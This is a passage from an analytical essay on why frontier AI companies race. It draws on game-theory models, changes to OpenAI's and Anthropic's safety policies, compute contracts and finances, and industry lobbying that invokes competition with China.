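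A large enough danger changes the companies' incentives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly everything, is not even in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes others more likely to race. Suppose the danger cut the payoff for going fast alone from 8 to 5 in the opening table. Each company would then do better to be careful if it trusted the other to be careful, though going fast would still be the best reply to a rival that went fast.

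*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If firms are slow enough to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. A firm also has less reason to stop first if it thinks its rival may be the reckless kind that never stops. When firms have only moderate trust that their rivals aren't reckless, faster detection can even do harm, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

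*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause development and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. Of racing and lasting joint restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, only restraint is when it is high, and either can happen in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

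In the 2013 model, more information is dangerous because teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can only use information to learn that they are behind. In the later account, firms keep watching each other and can use information to respond to a rival's restraint with their own. This account better fits companies that release several models a year, which makes secrecy about models in internal use a bigger worry than public rankings.

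### Someone other than Google

Amodei's view that the American companies could sort things out if not for China can be roughly tested, because for years they had little Chinese competition. Few people in the industry treated a Chinese company as a close rival until DeepSeek's models drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI launched that December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the exchange, along with other emails released through a lawsuit and by OpenAI itself. Musk later gave a more personal explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that he testified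 in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life.

In the emails from the first year, the competitors are Google, DeepMind, Facebook and Apple, not a foreign government. The record may be lopsided because the two sides of a lawsuit chose which emails to release, and Altman also wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement". But wanting anyone other than Google to win is almost exactly what Armstrong calls enmity. The founders hoped to make AI safer by adding a team to the race, though in the 2013 model an additional team usually makes the race more dangerous.

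OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's management responded by declaring a "code red". The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "upended" the work of many groups and moved staff to new AI products, according to a New York Times report summarized in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a test version of Bard, a chatbot that ran on a language model Google already had (Fortune, 2023). Two days later Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual error in Bard's publicity.

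Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT and could have built a chatbot earlier, but it had not hurried to release one. That changed in the ten weeks after ChatGPT came out because a competitor now had a chatbot. This is one of the clearest publicly documented cases of racing, and competition with China did not cause it.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter expressed concern about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", a line that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. It promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

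The company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, gained a clause in April 2025 that points the other way. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

- It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
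- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards more protective, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause as soon as it appeared. A company that must stay more careful than its rival can lower its standard towards the rival's but never below it, so two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering each other's standards without limit. But the least careful developer then sets the minimum standard for all the others. The condition about overall risk relies on the idea that a danger doesn't count if it would exist anyway, yet several companies that each add a little danger can together add a lot. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

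Anthropic went further and gave up a promise it made in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic has revised the policy five times in 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; promises to delay now depend on competitors |
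| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Adds that the company may still pause in other circumstances |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

No later version restored the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

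Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains two promises to delay. If Anthropic is clearly first to a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will hold back until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a company would lose most by pausing.

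The policy is defensible as a strategy. In the repeated game, each of the two companies restrains the other by being careful as long as the other is careful, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. GovAI's first reaction was still rather negative. The difficulty is that Anthropic has to judge mostly from outside how careful its competitors are.

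### What a lead is worth

A lead helps a company attract and keep staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk urged even higher pay, warning that OpenAI would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind". Good researchers like to work with other good researchers and on the best models, so a company that falls behind may lose the people it needs to catch up.

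Companies also race for the highest scores on published tests (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Rankings help customers choose, and they let every company see how close the next one is. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If so, an American company that delays a release by two months risks losing its place to another American company well before a Chinese one catches up.

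A lead is worth more when AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. When progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead amounts to twice as much progress. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for roughly this kind of doubling, and the company said the same month that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

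Gan's equations show how quickly a small lead can grow. If two identical companies start three months apart, the first is ahead by about 6 per cent of the whole distance six months into the takeoff period. When it finishes, in month 18, the other is only about halfway. A company that expects progress to accelerate like this has a strong reason to hurry now, while the gaps are small. It could use a big lead to slow down, as Anthropic's policy promises, but it has to get the lead first.

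### Companies that held back

Companies also held models back several times in 2026. Anthropic limited its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organizations. In August, OpenAI paused development of some models while it worked on signs of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

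These pauses contradict any theory in which companies always go as fast as they can. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's theory, in which firms hold back once the danger is great enough, because they came as models began to break into real computer systems. Siegler also lists less flattering explanations for the pauses, such as a shortage of compute, a wish to control spending, or an attempt to shut out smaller competitors.

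There is little evidence that holding back models cost either company much. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the shelved model's planned date. Anthropic released a version of its Mythos model with stronger safeguards to the general public, so it gave up some sales but kept most of the market. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent at the opening when it announced the six-week delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors were also reacting to the rest of Amodei's essay, but they evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

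Either those investors were wrong or the race is less steep than Gan assumes. In Gan's calibration, a company six weeks behind an identical rival is only two-thirds of the way through when the rival finishes. Anthropic's delay also applied to the training of one model, and much of its other research continued. It had released new models three weeks before the announcement.

Whether rivals respond matters more than what the company loses by pausing. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the cooperative pace, the other two slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if all three had adopted it. It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's competitors will slow even that much, although OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on the same day as Amodei's essay.

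### Competing on safety

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more cautious, which he calls a "race to the top". A company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds can publish its safety methods for others to copy and attract people who care about safety, which makes other companies want to match it. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

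Consider the case in the opening table where one company is careful and the other is fast. Suppose safety-minded staff and customers move b points from the fast company to the careful one, so that the fast company earns 8 − b and the careful one 2 + b. If b is greater than 2, being careful is the best reply whatever the other company does, and the companies no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore sound in principle, and the disagreement is about the size of b.

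Some evidence suggests that b is above zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's first policy. Amodei's hiring story also supports this, although he is not a neutral source. However, Anthropic dropped the strongest promise in its own policy because it did not expect others to match it. Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges a tension in his strategy, which works best for the company in front, even though being in front speeds up the whole field.

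Some of Anthropic's former allies think the second effect has outweighed the first. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, Nolan reports, and some of them say it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Just before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects instead that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

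Competition on safety probably works best for practices that are visible and easy to adopt, like publishing a framework or letting in outside testers. Companies have a harder time competing by slowing down, because customers pay for the better model and cannot easily see the extra months of care behind a later one. Anthropic has said it will publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If a competitor adopts a similar policy and slows down because of it, Amodei will have much better evidence that competition on safety can affect speed.

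## How investment and computing contracts commit companies to speed

The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November postponed training a model but not the company's payments for compute. Frontier AI companies reserve chips and data-centre capacity years ahead, and they owe much of the money whether or not they use the capacity. Investors supply cash because they expect revenue to grow fast. Companies would owe these payments whatever Chinese companies did, so the payments are a likely reason for them to keep racing even without a foreign rival.

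### How expected growth becomes a fixed bill

AI developers commit themselves to growth when they spend the money they raise on long-term computing contracts. A cloud company that builds a data centre for one large developer wants a guarantee of payment, so the developer signs a contract with fixed payments over several years. The developer then needs enough revenue to make those payments. Its customers can switch to a better model, so it needs a better model to earn that revenue, and training one takes more compute. Selling new shares does not by itself oblige the developer to grow, because the buyers have no right to get their money back.

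In a hypothetical example, a company owes $40 billion a year for compute and has revenue of $25 billion. Salaries and other costs use up 40 per cent of revenue, which leaves 60 per cent for compute. The company breaks even when its annual revenue reaches

40 / 0.6 ≈ $67 billion

The company's present revenue covers $15 billion of the bill, so it has to borrow or raise the other $25 billion. If revenue doubles every year, the company breaks even after about 17 months, by which time it has needed about $20.5 billion in outside funding.

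Suppose the company instead stands still for six months to work on safety. Revenue stays at $25 billion and then follows the same growth path half a year late. The extra money it has to find is half a year of the present shortfall:

½ × (40 − 0.6 × 25) = $12.5 billion

The total rises to about $33 billion. The extra $12.5 billion depends on the shortfall when the pause begins, not on how fast revenue grows afterwards, because the pause delays that growth without changing its pace. A pause is therefore most expensive for a company whose revenue is far from covering its bill.

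A company that stops training a new model can keep selling the old one, so its revenue may grow for a while. But compute bills rise as new data centres open, so a company that pauses could end up with a larger bill and no more revenue than the year before.

A company can also rent out compute it isn't using. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a 30 billion revenue run rate*, xAI rented Anthropic capacity in its Colossus 1 data centre that users of its chatbot, Grok, had never filled. If the company in the example could rent out a quarter of its compute at cost, the pause would add only $7.5 billion. But the most likely tenant is a competitor, which would use the compute to go faster.

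### What Anthropic and OpenAI owe

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. Rijo (2026) sets out those results in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from journalists. Many are in a Wall Street Journal report that 박 (2026) summarizes in Korean in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

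On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and offered 980 million of them, nearly all new (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised about $79 billion for the company before fees and valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and now plans to list in 2027. In November it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

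| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as an annual rate | $68 billion (third quarter) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Recent growth | 47% over the previous quarter | almost none since September |
| Compute commitments | about $895 billion over some two decades | about $750 billion by the end of the 2020s |
| Cash in hand | $131 billion before the listing | more than $130 billion (end of September) |
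| Cash flow in 2026 | $6.6 billion from operations in nine months | expects to burn $45 billion over the year |

Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year. That was 58 per cent of its revenue. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, but only because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. With costs at that level, it could stand still for six months without raising much more money.

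Anthropic's compute bill will grow. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes contracts worth $417 billion that start in 2026 or 2027, and others worth at least $125 billion that start between 2028 and 2031. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments. It said this cost significantly more than the same capacity would under multi-year contracts. A company that wants to be able to stop therefore has to pay more for its compute.

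Anthropic's income is far less certain. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, little more than 1 per cent of what Anthropic has since committed to spend. To meet its commitments, the company wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It also expects its growth rate to decline. Most risk factors are poor evidence of what managers worry about, because lawyers include remote dangers to protect companies from lawsuits. This warning is more convincing because the accounts show both the contracts and the revenue.

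OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). If its $750 billion of commitments fell evenly on the four years from 2027 to 2030, it would owe almost $190 billion a year. If 60 per cent of its revenue were available for compute, it would need annual revenue of more than $310 billion, about six times what it earns now. OpenAI may well renegotiate some of these contracts, and its suppliers might prefer that to its bankruptcy.

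Shareholders also expect growth beyond what the contracts require. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annual revenue. If investors eventually valued it at six times revenue, as they might a mature software company, it would need $250 billion of annual revenue to maintain that price.

### Why revenue depends on the next model

OpenAI's 2026 revenue shows how closely sales can follow model releases. Deutscher reports that growth was slow in the first half of the year and picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Revenue then stalled in October and November. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Forlini (2026) drew the same connection in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

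Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Its revenue grew by 144 per cent from the first quarter to the second, but by 47 per cent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking Anthropic's models while OpenAI's were improving. These are the judgements of insiders and a commentator, and OpenAI also introduced new products for office work and coding in the summer. Still, both companies grew more slowly when customers thought less of their models.

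Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that on 3 December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to judge projects by "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. He told them to plan about six months ahead because "two years is an eternity in AI". He connected the change to the planned IPO, which he said would bring more scrutiny of the company's business figures. OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, such as drug development.

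Discounting alone is a weak reason to hurry. Gan assumed a discount rate for impatience of 0.25 per cent a month, at which a six-month delay reduces the value of future revenue by only about 1.5 per cent. OpenAI has stronger reasons to hurry because its revenue is almost 20 per cent below target and it wants to sell shares next year.

Pausing training is wasteful for AI companies because most of the compute they buy goes into making models. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, but serving its customers cost only $2.4 billion, and most of the rest went into research and development. If it stopped training for long, it would have to use those chips for something else, such as safety research, or pay for them to sit idle.

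Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A month later, Anthropic did delay training unilaterally, but only by six weeks. It may be able to afford a short pause more easily than its filing implied, because it has had more than $200 billion in cash since the listing.

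### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Some suppliers also help it pay for compute. Forlini's account of the filing lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an Amazon credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers more compute.

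Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on its chips. The chip maker gets its cash back as sales and keeps the shares. If the AI company slows down and orders less, the chip maker loses sales and its shares in the AI company probably fall too, so it has reason to hope that its customer keeps buying.

Siegler points out that Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In theory, an owner of two rivals should want them to compete less. An investor with 10 per cent of each company gains nothing if one takes $100 billion of value from the other, because it makes $10 billion on the first stake and loses $10 billion on the second. If racing also costs both companies money, the investor would prefer that both slow down.

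But Microsoft and Amazon also sell compute, and a race between two customers increases their sales whoever wins. They probably care more about keeping both customers in business than about which is ahead. This is an inference from their financial interests, not from any record of a supplier telling an AI company to hurry. At Anthropic, such partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they would have to apply any pressure through their contracts and credit.

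Bad news at one company also lowers the value of others. In October investors sold AI shares after a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than they had believed (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). They sold again in December after the Journal's report. A company that slows down on purpose and misses its revenue targets could therefore make it more expensive for its suppliers and competitors to raise money.

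### Shareholders and staff

Anthropic's new shareholders have little formal power to make it hurry. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to hire, since AI companies pay staff partly in shares.

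An employee with 100,000 shares had $8.3 million at the listing price, and would lose $830,000 if a pause lowered the price by 10 per cent. The people who understand the dangers best may therefore lose the most money by acting on them. This effect is easy to exaggerate, because some employees of the leading companies have publicly called for a slower pace, and people who are already rich can more easily afford to lose money or resign.

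Shareholders also carry only part of the risk, because they can lose no more than the price of their shares, however much harm the company does to other people. Even a perfectly informed investor would therefore accept more danger than the public should. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

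In September Amodei wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's dangers worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. The criticism is partly fair because a listing adds shareholders who want growth. But Anthropic had already signed most of its compute contracts, so postponing the listing would have left it with the same bills and $79 billion less to pay them.

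### How this differs from building weapons

A data-centre owner runs a greater risk of not being paid than an arms maker does, because its customer is an AI company that can run out of money rather than a government that can raise taxes. Governments have also rescued arms makers, as Congress did in 1971 when it guaranteed loans to Lockheed. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing for chips, but she backed away from the idea within a day. Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bail-out because other companies could replace one that failed. The American government might reconsider if a failure also threatened cloud companies and banks.

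Data centres are also harder to slow down than weapons plants. The Clinton administration kept weapons programmes going by stretching their schedules, and a shipyard can cut its production from three submarines to one. But a chip loses much of its value within a few years because better ones replace it, so an owner who leaves it idle cannot make up the loss later.

The local politics of data centres are almost the reverse of those of weapons. Taxpayers everywhere share the cost of a weapon, while the jobs go to particular districts that contractors choose carefully. A data centre needs few workers once it is running, and its neighbours put up with the building while customers elsewhere use the AI. Many American communities have opposed new data centres, often because of utility bills, water use and air pollution, and in November 2026 the industry lost nearly all the local ballot measures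 on data centres.

A developer who loses a vote in one town can try the next, so these votes may move data centres more often than they prevent them. But they can also delay a data centre, and customers usually start paying only when it opens. The delay leaves an AI company with less compute, but unlike a voluntary pause, it doesn't make the company pay for compute it isn't using.

### Whether a shortage of money slows the race

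If enough private investors refuse to fund AI companies, the companies will have to buy less compute and train smaller models. Some investors have become more cautious about OpenAI. The company reduced the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking, and Constantin reports that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round. Tighter budgets may also be a reason for some of this year's pauses.

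Less money does not necessarily make a company more careful. OpenAI responded to its missed target by telling staff to focus on projects that would earn money soon, but it still intends to keep up with the most capable reasoning models. A company short of cash may train a smaller model and still test it less. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams that know they are weak take more risks to make up for it.

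Investors who were wary of OpenAI could invest in other AI companies. Anthropic raised about seven times as much in November as OpenAI did. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. Anthropic's spending commitments were also still growing in the autumn. In the week between its two filings, the amount it had promised to spend on Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. Companies would be reducing their commitments if a shortage of capital were slowing the whole race.

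## How domestic interests shape claims about a foreign rival

Companies that owe hundreds of billions of dollars for compute want governments to let them build data centres and sell models quickly. Their executives also know more than almost anyone else about how good Chinese models are, so legislators often ask them whether China is about to overtake the United States, even though the executives would gain if the answer were yes. Much of the evidence of a foreign threat therefore comes from domestic groups with a commercial interest in it, which makes it hard to separate foreign rivalry from domestic incentives as explanations for AI racing.

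Threat inflation means presenting a foreign danger as greater than the available evidence supports. One example was the missile gap, when the Air Force, which wanted the most missiles, also made the highest estimates of the Soviet force. People can inflate a threat without lying, and an inflated threat can still be real.

### How a coalition sells a threat

The political scientist Jack Snyder asked in *Myths of Empire* (1991) why great powers keep expanding after expansion has begun to make them less safe. He studied Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. In each country, he argued, some groups gained a great deal from expansion while the harm was spread thinly across everyone else. These groups were usually too weak to get their way alone, so they traded support, a practice called logrolling.

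Suppose a country has five equal groups that share the cost of every policy. Three of them each want a policy that is worth 10 to that group alone and costs the country 15. If one group proposes its policy alone, it would gain 10 − 3 = 7, but the other four would lose 3 each, so they vote it down. If the three groups agree to pass all three policies, each of them gains 10 − 9 = 1. The package passes three votes to two, although the other two groups lose 9 each and the country as a whole loses 15.

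Germany before the First World War was Snyder's clearest case. Landowners wanted grain tariffs, which hurt Russia. Industrialists and the navy wanted a fleet, which alarmed Britain, and the army planned a quick attack on France. Few Germans wanted to antagonise all three countries at once, but the combined programme did.

The coalition also has to persuade the people who lose, and Snyder thought that its members did this by describing their own interests as requirements of national survival. They had an advantage because they knew more about the subject than the public did. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is racing. A company always warns of a race if there is one, and it also gives a false warning with probability q if there isn't. After hearing a warning, the legislator should put the chance of a race at

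0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

Suppose legislators put the chance of a foreign danger at 30 per cent, and a company is certain to warn them if the danger is real. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it would warn them even without a danger, its warning should raise their estimate to 68 per cent. If the company gains so much from alarm that this chance is 90 per cent, the warning should raise the estimate only to 32 per cent. Threat inflation works when legislators treat the second kind of company as if it were the first. But a warning from a company that always warns is no reason to lower the estimate below 30 per cent, so showing that a company has an interest in alarm does not show that the danger is absent.

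Snyder added that the people who spread these arguments often came to believe them, which made it hard to change course when the policy failed. He expected the damage to be worst where a few groups shared power, since in a democracy the people who pay for a policy have more chance to vote against it.

### The claim of a race with China

American alarm about Chinese AI grew out of the State Council's 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an official who concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting technologies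 such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

The claim gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. The commission said China's progress should concern all Americans. It called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The members' knowledge of the technology was a good reason to appoint them, but some worked for companies that stood to sell more to the government.

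In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, went further and recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress has not created one.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several submissions that companies made to the White House in March 2025 about its forthcoming AI Action Plan. The companies agreed that the United States was in a contest, and each asked for things that suited its own business.

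| Company | Claim about the contest | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030 | Voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state laws; freer use of copyrighted training data |
| Google | Policy decisions will determine the outcome of a global AI competition | A federal law overriding state laws on frontier models |
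| Anthropic | China is advancing towards powerful AI with military uses | More energy for data centres, fewer barriers to deployment, federal testing of powerful models, tighter chip controls |

Anthropic's request for federal testing does not fit the idea that companies mention China only to avoid oversight. OpenAI's submission fits it better. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, attached to every policy proposal.

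The companies' requests about state laws followed an earlier fight in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it covered only the largest models, regardless of their actual risk.

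In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Lawfare quotes the line "we can't let China get the upper hand" from an advertisement for the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with adversaries as the reason.

Opponents of a slower pace made the same argument in 2026. Zuckerberg's August essay recommended accelerating American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Trump's answer to Amodei's call for slowing in September was also about keeping the American lead. Amodei himself had made a version of the argument in 2023, when he told senators that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values.

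### Chip sellers against chip controls

The companies agree that America must win but disagree about how. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China has less compute. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger controls. David Sacks sided with Nvidia while advising Trump on AI, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips to give China less reason to make its own.

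Each company's position suits its business. Anthropic competes with Chinese models and doesn't sell chips, while Nvidia loses a large market when the government restricts exports to China. Both can still be sincere, because nobody knows whether controls will hold China back more than they encourage it to build its own industry. The split matters for Snyder's theory because logrolling requires the groups to support one another's policies. AI developers and chip makers both want data centres, so they can cooperate on permits and energy, but they cannot both get their way on exports.

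### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million on all its issues. The larger sums for AI policy went to super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the biggest AI network of this kind, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws, and says it opposes policies that would help China gain AI superiority. Its backers aimed to block state rules and punish the legislators who promote them, according to *What AI companies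 want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future had helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

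Sledge compared federal spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that, as of late October, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

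Leading the Future lost its most expensive competitive race in November. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

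Over the whole campaign, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. The companies could easily spend far more, so their defeats in 2026 do not show that political money will keep failing. The defeats do fit Snyder's view that voters in a democracy can resist a concentrated interest once they notice the cost. Voters noticed data centres, which raised their electricity bills, much sooner than they noticed arguments about China.

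Campaign totals also exclude cheaper kinds of influence. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. Several of Trump's AI officials came from the industry, including Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, which sells data services to AI developers and the Pentagon.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

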